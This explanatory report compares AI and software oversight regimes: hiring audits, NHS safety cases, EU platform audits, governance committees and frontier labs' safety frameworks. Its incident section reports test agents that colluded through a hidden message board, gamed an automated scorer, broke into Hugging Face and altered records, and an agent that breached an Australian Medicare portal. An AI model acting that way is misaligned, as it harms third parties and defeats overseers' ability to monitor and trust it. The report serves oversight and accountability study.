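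A coding error in one version of QRISK2, a calculator that estimates patients' risk of heart disease and stroke, went undetected or uncorrected for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people. Oskrochi and colleagues cite this error to dispute an argument by a council of NHS clinical safety officers that software with many years of trouble-free use is probably less risky. The error shows that years without a known problem are poor evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that a safety case would have caught it.

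NHS England was reviewing both standards in 2025, partly because of the spread of AI. Oskrochi and colleagues want the new versions to include outside checks on compliance, a central database of manufacturers' safety cases, and a way for hospitals using the same product to share what they learn about it. They did not count AI products separately, so compliance for AI could differ from that for other software.

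### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates for having more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. As Google (2025) explains in its response to its own audit, each must pay for an independent audit. The auditor gives an opinion on each duty, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and the platform must publish the report. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 duties.

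*Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, published in Compact by staff of the accounting firm KPMG, reports that 18 of the 19 audits in the first cycle, in 2024, included negative conclusions, with Wikipedia the only exception. Of the 23 platforms and search engines in the second cycle, 19 received negative opinions. Stripchat's was positive, Snapchat's was positive with comments, and the reports on Temu and XNXX were not published with the rest. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* found that content moderation duties received the most negative opinions.

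With so many duties, however, even a careful platform would often fail at least one. A platform with an independent 99% chance of passing each of 178 duties would pass all of them only 17% of the time. Which duties platforms failed is therefore more useful information than how many reports contained a failure.

Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as threats to public health or elections. Auditors were much more lenient on these duties. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that only X received a negative opinion on them in the first cycle. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok declined to give opinions on the main risk duties because the Commission was already investigating those platforms. They argued that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects they also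 feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

Holznagel (2025) argues in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the law does not allow auditors to skip these duties. The accounting firm EY left 14 provisions out of its audit of Facebook. This practice removes scrutiny where there are already signs of a problem, which is where an audit is most useful.

### What the platform auditors examined

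EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, using methods from financial auditing. According to Holznagel, EY agreed with Facebook's owner, Meta, that it would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. Where the law requires a "timely" decision on a user's complaint, EY's report gives Facebook's own definition of 72 hours. An auditor who accepts such definitions is checking whether the company meets its own standard. Publishing the definitions is still useful, because regulators and users can now argue that 72 hours is too long.

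The auditors did little to test the platforms' algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY expresses no opinion on the algorithms' "design, operation, and monitoring", and Holznagel found similar statements in reports by the other two firms. EY did check YouTube's code and documentation against the platform's public description of how it recommends videos. That check can show whether the description is false, but not whether the system keeps recommending harmful videos to a teenager.

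*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four first-cycle audit reports on duties concerning algorithms and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. It proposes that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. It cites earlier research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who checked only that each video came with an explanation would not have discovered that these explanations were false.

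DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared auditors' assessments of eight platforms' rules on influencer advertising. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors interpreted the duty differently and some tested it more carefully than others.

### What happened after a critical audit

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions even on duties under investigation. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed the risks from its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X declined to act on these findings, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second audit, X hired BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

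Critics of client-paid auditing would predict this, but it is only one case. AliExpress also changed auditors, the other 17 platforms from the first cycle kept theirs, and some EU laws require companies to change auditors regularly to protect independence. But X could reasonably expect its new auditor, BDO, to be less critical, because BDO belonged to an industry group that had advised its members to withhold such opinions.

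The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties. The investigation had begun in 2023, before the first audit reports came out, and Albert notes that the Commission's decisions rest on its own legal findings. At the time of the fine, the Commission had not decided whether X had broken its duties on systemic risk. Scott (2025) reports in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that the Commission and national regulators had searched the platforms' risk assessments and audits for the most common risks. The audits therefore gave regulators information, but there is little sign that a bad audit led directly to a penalty.

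### Who decides, who checks and who can see

The three laws differ in who decides that a duty applies, who checks compliance and what the public can see.

| | Hiring tools in New York | Health software in England | Large platforms in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the duty applies | Employer | In practice, each NHS organisation | European Commission |
| Who checks | City agency, mostly after complaints | No central body | Auditor the platform pays, then the Commission |
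| What is public | Summaries on employers' websites | No central record of compliance | Audit reports, with some redactions |
| What researchers found | Audits from 5% of employers searched | Both documents for 17.3% of deployments | Reports from all 19 platforms in the first cycle |

The Commission decides which platforms are covered, so anyone can see whether a report is missing. That probably helps explain why all 19 published one. But these are also some of the world's richest companies, with large legal departments, and a fine of €120 million is a stronger threat than $1,500 a day. The comparison can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

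Infrastructure regulators could use the same approach with little extra work, since they already know who runs the waterworks and power stations. A regulator could require each utility to list all its AI systems and give a reason for any it considers exempt. Eastmere would then have to state in writing that its operators, rather than the software, decide the dose, and an inspector could compare that statement with the event log.

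A list helps only if someone competent checks its entries. The New York department reviewed 32 audits and apparently missed nearly everything the state auditors flagged. The state auditors discovered this by repeating the department's review, much as independent engineers repeated pollution readings in Gujarat. Reviewing even a small random sample a second time would show a regulator how much its own staff miss.

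Publishing audits allowed researchers to discover how little some platform audits had tested, but it also gave New York employers a reason to hide bad results. For infrastructure, a published hazard log could also show attackers where a plant is weak. A regulator could instead receive the full documents in confidence and publish only a list of them, with their dates and who checked them. Outsiders could then count missing documents, but they would have to trust the regulator to judge the quality of those submitted.

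### Whether compliance reduced harm

None of these records links compliance to a change in harm. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't know whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or made it harder to monitor. The NHS study has no data on whether patients are safer where the documents exist. Liberties, a civil-liberties group, compared two years of the platforms' risk reports and found "no meaningful evolution" in how the platforms describe and address threats to elections and public debate. The comparison covers only what the platforms reported, so it doesn't show whether the threats themselves grew or shrank.

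Simply comparing organisations that comply with ones that don't could mislead, because those that comply may also be better at noticing and reporting incidents. For example, if hospitals with safety cases reported 30 software incidents a year per 100 products and hospitals without them reported 10, the safety cases might look harmful even if they weren't.

The NHS backlog could be used to test how the documents affect patient safety. Extrapolating from their data, Oskrochi and colleagues estimate that more than 10,000 deployments have neither document, far too many to deal with at once. NHS England could group products by risk, start with the most dangerous, and randomly choose which hospitals get help first within each group. Reviewers who didn't know which hospitals had received help could then check all of them for the same kinds of error, such as prescriptions sent to the wrong place.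 Fewer such errors at the hospitals with new safety cases would be direct evidence that the documents protect patients.

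## Governance committees: surveys and institutional records

Employers in New York decided for themselves whether the hiring law covered their software, and some NHS organisations had no central list of the products they used. A governance committee could fix both problems if every high-impact use needed its approval and it recorded its decisions. Such committees are common in American hospitals, but little public information exists about what they refuse.

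### How a committee is supposed to work

A committee's members each know a different part of the risk. At a utility, the operations manager knows how staff use the software, the control engineer knows what equipment it can operate, and the security lead knows who might attack it. CISA's guidance for operators lists similar people. The chair should come from a department that gains nothing from the system.

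The committee reviews new high-impact uses before launch. It also reviews model updates, serious audit findings, and any hazard log entry whose risk has risen above the agreed limit. It would be overwhelmed if it had to review everything. If a utility has 40 AI uses and each takes half an hour to review, the committee needs ten two-hour meetings for all of them. If only six are high-impact, it needs two meetings for those. Whoever decides which uses are high-impact has a lot of power, so the committee should recheck a sample of those labelled low-risk.

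The committee can approve a use, restrict it to certain hours or sites, send it back for changes, or stop it. An emergency can't wait for a meeting, so a shift supervisor should be able to switch the system off without anyone else's approval. Only the committee should be able to switch it back on. A department can appeal a refusal to the chief executive, who has to give the board written reasons for the decision.

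Committee members use the hazard log to see which risks are still open and who is late in fixing them. They use audit findings to check whether the controls in the log work. Auditors can also examine the committee itself. Gomez and colleagues include safety committees, release decisions and powers to override controls in the scope of an internal audit.

### Eastmere decides about an update

Eastmere's return to model version 4.1 illustrates how this might work. Version 4.2 had raised the expected rate of overdoses in entry H-07 to once in 250 years, four times the tolerable limit. The duty manager switched back to 4.1 the same day under a standing rule, and the committee met that week to decide what to do about 4.2.

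The operations manager wanted to keep the new version because it saved $500 of chlorine a week. He proposed using it only by day, when operators read the advice, and setting the dose by hand at night. That would halve both dangerous recommendations, to two a year, and expected overdoses, to one in 500 years. If daytime operators caught even half of those two recommendations, the risk would be back within the limit.

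The maintenance manager noticed that dangerous advice reaches the fixed band only if the second sensor has failed to raise the alarm. In that case, the operator might well see two readings that agree, so the dose would look right. The committee decided that it couldn't count on operators to catch half of these cases.

The control engineer needed six weeks to add a limit on sudden dose increases. Waiting for the limit would cost $3,000 in chlorine. Using 4.2 all day during those weeks would add about a 1 in 2,900 chance of an overdose. Waiting was therefore worth the money if an overdose would cost more than about $8.7 million. The committee thought an overdose could easily cost more than that in a town of 200,000 people.

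The committee refused version 4.2 until the new limit had passed a test, made the control engineer responsible for the work, and recorded these decisions in H-07. It also asked the outside auditor to look at the test results. If the maintenance manager had not attended, the committee might well have approved the daytime plan.

### What hospitals report

A 2025 study in *Health Affairs* covered 2,425 American hospitals that had answered a national survey in 2023. According to the University of Minnesota, about 65% used predictive models, most often to forecast how inpatients would fare. Of those, 61% had tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals ran these tests on their own health systems' data, and that those with high operating margins were more likely to do so. Local tests matter because a model that predicts readmissions well in a city may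 do badly in a rural area where patients live hours from the hospital.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the next round of the survey for the US government. In 2024, 2,253 hospitals replied, a response rate of 51%. Of those that answered the question about predictive AI, 71% used it. The table shows how many of these hospitals tested their models.

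| Test | Any models, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | Any models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Checks after launch | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

Both analyses used the same survey, and the *Health Affairs* figures are close to the 2023 shares for all or most models. The difference between 61% in one and 82% in the other is therefore not evidence that testing rose sharply. The improvement is that more hospitals now test most of their models instead of a few.

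Hospitals in the 2024 survey also reported who was accountable for evaluating the models. The most common answer was a committee or task force specifically for predictive AI (66%), followed by department leaders (60%). Most hospitals (74%) named more than one group. Chang and colleagues compare this to banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a financial model. But in a bank the three groups have different jobs. When a hospital makes four groups accountable for the same evaluation, as a quarter did, each may assume another has done it.

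Some hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested for accuracy (15%) or bias (21%), even though the person answering was typically the chief information officer. If a committee had regularly used the test results, more respondents would probably have known about them.

Chang and colleagues weighted the replies to correct for differences in size, ownership and location between hospitals that answered and those that didn't. This weighting can't correct for bias if hospitals with poor governance were less likely to answer. In the extreme case, if none of the non-responding hospitals with AI had a committee, the true share with a committee would be about a third rather than two-thirds.

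Comparable public figures for power and water companies are hard to find. The hospital figures would probably overstate how well these companies oversee AI, because hospitals have used committees to approve drugs and research for decades. A small waterworks may have only one engineer who understands the AI system, and no one else able to question that engineer's judgment.

### Federal agencies and their exemptions

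A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to have AI governance boards and to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. According to the National Law Review's summary, a use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, privacy or safety. The practices include testing before launch, impact assessments, human oversight, monitoring and a way to appeal.

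Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply these practices or stop the uses. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. The Labor Department, NASA and several others had met the requirements. Others were still working on them or had relabelled some uses, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline altogether.

The Department of Energy, for example, changed the label on two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to "not high-impact", which FedScoop notes exempted them from the requirements. This may have been the right decision, since an office assistant that drafts emails hardly belongs in the same category as software that decides who gets a benefit. But an agency could also change a label to avoid the work. The public inventories let outsiders see that the label had changed, but they need to see the reasons to judge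 whether the change was justified.

In August 2026, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised other agencies that some uses of AI in hiring probably fall outside the high-impact category. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that these include uses that support the evaluation of applicants. As in New York, the employer can avoid scrutiny by arguing that a person, not the AI, makes the decision.

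An agency can also keep the label and waive the requirements. It has to report its waivers, according to the official *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). The National Archives lets its chief AI officer grant one only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written determination. The Department of Homeland Security now has a much looser rule, under which its chief AI officer may waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reported that experts were alarmed by this. A governance board's objection to a use may have little effect if one official can waive the rule it was based on.

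Committees can also set conditions that an agency cannot meet. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture, which has lost staff, holds the view stated in the title. A committee can easily reach a compromise by approving a system on the condition that a person checks each output. Members should first ask how many outputs there are, how long each check takes and who will do it.

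The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has reviewed parts of this system. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that federal use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024. According to CDO Magazine, the four agencies in that review risked repeating mistakes when they bought AI, and all four agreed to require staff to collect lessons learned. In another review, GAO found that agencies needed more direction on privacy risks. Neither review measures how often a governance board has changed or blocked a use of AI.

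### Committees at AI developers

By late 2025, twelve companies that build advanced AI models had published safety frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored these frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score for governance was 20%, and scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic.

| Commitment | Highest scores | Other companies |
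|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | Six companies at 75% | Four at 50% or more; xAI and Cohere at 10% |
| Risk committee of managers | G42 at 90% | Meta at 25%, Amazon at 10%, nine at 0% |
| Risk oversight by the board | OpenAI and Naver at 90% | Anthropic at 25%, nine at 10% or less |
| Outside audit or review | G42 at 90%, Anthropic at 75% | OpenAI at 50%, several at 10% |
| No interference with outside evaluators' reports | None | All twelve at 0% |

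Most companies had written down how they would decide, but few had given a standing group the job of challenging the decision. The study's count of three companies with a board-level risk committee is generous, because it includes Anthropic, which the study says has no designated one. Much of the outside review was optional. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures.

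The scores are based on companies' public commitments, so a company with a strict committee that it never mentioned in public would score badly, while one with an impressive committee that never met could score well. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge this limitation and say that scoring also involves judgement.

OpenAI shows how a high score can coexist with limited power. Its Safety Advisory Group, drawn from leaders across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations. A board committee oversees leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Leadership can also decide without the advisory group's participation, so the group can influence decisions but cannot veto them.

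OpenAI has changed some of this since the scoring. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, commits the company to assess the framework every year and to log material changes publicly, with reasons, within 30 days. That addresses one of SaferAI's complaints, that outsiders couldn't tell whether a revision had improved a framework or weakened it. The new document still says only that OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for input.

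OpenAI has since gone further. In November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site at the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that.

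Two days after announcing the pilot, OpenAI described a series of safety reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by company staff, and release to customers. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that a model and its safeguards must pass a review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI says it will stop training or hold back the release if the evidence is insufficient.

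OpenAI uses different safeguards at each stage because the dangers differ. During research, it mainly isolates and monitors the model. When employees use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so reviewers test beforehand whether it tries to get around safety restrictions. Before a public release, outsiders also test the most capable models.

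Reviewing a model at each of these points makes more sense than reviewing it only once before release, because by then it may have spent months inside the company's systems. The advisory group may check the decisions at each stage, but OpenAI has not made this check a condition of every move. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, also says that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and it describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

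Even a strict committee review is too slow for some decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a research model had reached the internet, and a person began to investigate 3 minutes later. Staff stopped the job after 2.5 hours. The company can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞. A committee can't meet that quickly, so it has to decide beforehand who may give the order and on what evidence.

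### Early warning or rubber stamp

Supporters of committees argue that the worst problems often arise because departments don't know what the others are doing. The people who buy an AI system may not know that the network team will connect it to the controller, and the network team may not know that the night shift accepts every recommendation. A meeting before launch can bring this to light, when finding out later may mean a redesign or an accident. A committee also makes it easier for a junior safety engineer to object, since objecting is then part of the job.

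One complaint is that committees delay useful work, which can itself cause harm. A hospital that waits six months to approve a model that spots infections early may lose patients whom the model would have saved. The problem is worse for software that changes quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that AI developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a committee that meets quarterly would meet roughly once per release. Risk levels and standing rules can shorten the wait, as they did at Eastmere, but only if the committee doesn't try to review everything.

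Critics also say that committees lack authority, and the records support this. OpenAI's leadership can reject its advisory group's advice, Homeland Security's chief AI officer can waive any rule, and federal agencies can relabel a use so that the requirements no longer apply. This doesn't prove that anyone has misused these powers, and someone has to be able to overrule a committee that is wrong. But a committee gains little from a veto if whoever overrules it doesn't have to justify the decision, so requiring a written reason and a report to the board matters more than the committee's size.

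The accusation that committees approve almost everything is harder to judge. A high approval rate might mean that members don't read the papers, or that staff expect hard questions and fix the obvious problems before applying. The two invented committees below have the same approval rate.

| In one year | Committee A | Committee B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 50 | 50 |
| Proposals approved | 49 | 49 |
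| Approved after changes the committee asked for | 20 | 0 |
| Required changes still working six months later | 18 of 20 | None required |
| AI uses found running without approval | 1 | 12 |

Asking for the approval rate in a survey would distinguish them no better than asking only whether a committee existed.

### Measuring what a committee changes

Hospitals could start by publishing the figures in that table, without naming the products or describing any weakness an attacker could use. The count of unapproved uses is especially informative because staff may bypass a slow or unpopular committee, and the committee's minutes would not show this. To find these uses, someone would have to search the network and the purchasing records.

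Any difference in accident rates between hospitals with and without committees would partly reflect hospital size. Larger hospitals are more likely to use AI and to test it locally, and they have more specialists who might prevent errors even without a committee. Chang and colleagues compare testing rates by size, location and software vendor, but not by whether a hospital has a committee. That comparison would be easy to add to the next survey, but it couldn't separate the committee's effect from the effect of a bigger budget.

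Testing committees with deliberately flawed proposals would give a more direct measure. Over a year, an outside reviewer could add ten proposals with known problems to a committee's normal workload. Only the chair would know which they were, and would keep them from going live. At Eastmere, one such proposal might rely on an operator noticing an error that the operator's screen doesn't show. If a committee caught only two of the ten, it would have trouble claiming that its high approval rate reflected good proposals.

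A large hospital group that receives 200 medium-risk AI proposals a year could also run a trial, randomly sending half to the full committee and half to one trained reviewer with the same power to refuse. Six months after each decision, inspectors who don't know which route a proposal took would check whether the hospital is running the tool with a serious uncontrolled hazard. If they found 15 such cases among the committee's proposals and 30 among the reviewer's, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. If the reviewer did as well as the committee, the group could reserve the committee's time for the systems most likely to kill someone.

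## Case reports: what investigators could learn after a failure

An accident tests an organisation's controls without a planned trial, and investigators sometimes find that a warning had already been recorded. But case reports leave out the accidents that a control prevented, so they can make it look much less effective than it is. Suppose a group of utilities has 500 AI faults in a year, and staff catch 490 of them early by reading the event logs. The other ten cause accidents, and the logs are no help in eight of those. Anyone who read only the ten accident reports would think that logs fail 80% of the time, when they had been useful in 492 of 500 cases.

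The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a May 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The report drew on information from four AI companies and documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Nobody can calculate a rate from this count without knowing how many tasks the agents had carried out.

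Five failures with detailed public records involved an AI company's tests, a government website, two cars and a maker of breast implants. None involved AI at a power station or waterworks, so applying their lessons to a plant like Eastmere requires some inference.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which they had not intended.

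*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems.

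OpenAI had seen signs of trouble in May, when one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about similar activity, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. People had looked at the record, so better logging would not have changed the outcome that day, but a rule agreed beforehand about when to stop might have.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

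### What the outside investigators could examine

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

| | Terms and material |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Questions | Seven, including one that OpenAI added |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July or later |
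| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts, with the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million message board entries |
| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers |
| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| Out of scope | Safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes |

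The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set. The extra time changed their account. For example, they learned only on the third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was the name of an agent.

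They also tested how complete the records were. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their set included the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that small gaps in many transcripts reduced the share of activity they had to a little over 90%. An auditor at Eastmere could do the same by picking 100 pump changes from the controller's records and looking for each in the AI system's log.

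Other weaknesses were harder to fix. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the estimates against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The agents had also altered some of the records, and the investigators couldn't rule out having missed other alterations.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so the investigators used AI agents for most of the reading. These AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them. Using a model that was also involved in the attack would put the investigation at or near the bottom of Ghanem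 and Al-Bander's scale for shared technology. The investigators say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI, which is surely right, but they could have got a second opinion from another developer's open-weight model running on OpenAI's computers.

### What they found out

The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. A common account had said they were looking for the answers to the test, but within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce answers without solving the tasks. They expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI had never switched on that check.

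In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the scorer. Common Dreams, reporting on an article by two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, said instead that the agents had hidden their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers. Greenblatt's account suggests that the design of the test was part of the cause, but people could still be misled, since they may rely on the same records as a scorer.

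The investigators did not learn much of what an operator would need to know to prevent a repeat. An internal research model had driven about 95% of the attack, and they could not run it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore could not test whether the model would do the same again, or something worse in another setting. They also didn't examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, two topics that METR had earlier said such an investigation could cover.

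### A precedent and its critics

Wijk and his colleagues believe the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. OpenAI shared over a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, while its own inquiry was still under way. Platformer notes that nobody had required the company to make so much public. According to Goyal and colleagues, the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which covers only "critical safety incidents". The law defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the breach happened during one.

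On 10 August, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked OpenAI for its logs. In reply, OpenAI cited its published material and the METR and Redwood report. Casar (2026) answered that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release. He still wanted to know how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, what had happened to the credentials they took, and whether the required safeguards had been in place before the test.

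Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry in September. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reports his complaint that the outside investigators "had limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack and its aftermath". He also accused OpenAI of redacting many important details from its own report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued against calling the investigation independent, because OpenAI could delete passages, refuse future access or stop providing free use of its models. The investigators partly concede the point. They write that knowing a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

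OpenAI's right to redact seems to have done little harm to the public report. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. But they state that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

The limits on scope constrained the investigators more. The alert of 27 June fell within the agreed dates, but they could not assess whether staff had been right to let the test continue, because safeguards were out of scope. Someone might have prevented the attack at that point. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but OpenAI had engaged them itself. A regulator could accept the METR and Redwood arrangements for data and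 still insist on setting the investigation's questions itself.

Casar's demand for the logs themselves is harder to support if it means publishing everything, because the transcripts describe a successful attack in detail and some contain working methods that others could copy. Giving a public investigator confidential access would answer most of his questions with less risk. Some officials can already compel a company to produce documents. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states asked it to preserve internal records.

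### Eighty-three days to an email

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website three weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. What followed can be reconstructed from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. The table uses the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

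| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
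| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI had a record of what its agent did, but found the incident only when it searched through billions of training and test runs. It told the victim four weeks later, by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. A victim that kept its web server logs for only 60 days would have deleted its own evidence of the incident three weeks before that email arrived.

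A reporting deadline would have solved part of the problem. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of documenting it, Services Australia would have learned of it about 26 days sooner. The first 54 days would still have passed, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Only closer monitoring of the agent could have shortened that delay.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have responded better. It also told an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

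The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, similarly found the timing and method of disclosure "inadequate", though it called OpenAI's later cooperation constructive. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which dealt well with malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise this new kind of incident. The review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time.

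Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists Services Australia among the agencies that helped with the review, so the agency that had overlooked the email for a day and a half helped judge the response. The government at first released only the 18 recommendations, on 10 November, so the emails tabled at a senator's request were a useful check on the official account.

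After reviewing its own logs, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. The company also offered supporting evidence, which is more useful than its assurance if the victim has the staff to examine it.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI also kept quiet for weeks about a third incident, in which its agents had used a German wiki as a message board.

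### The video that Cruise showed

Cars have recorded crash data for decades, and driverless cars record far more. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

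Cruise had video of the whole event, and its staff met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said the footage it saw had ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it had shown the full video. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had intended to let the video "speak for itself". Poor internet connections had interfered with the video in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it. The firm could read internal messages and interview staff, so it could establish what Cruise knew. It was less sure what each official had seen, because it had to rely on people's memories of the meetings.

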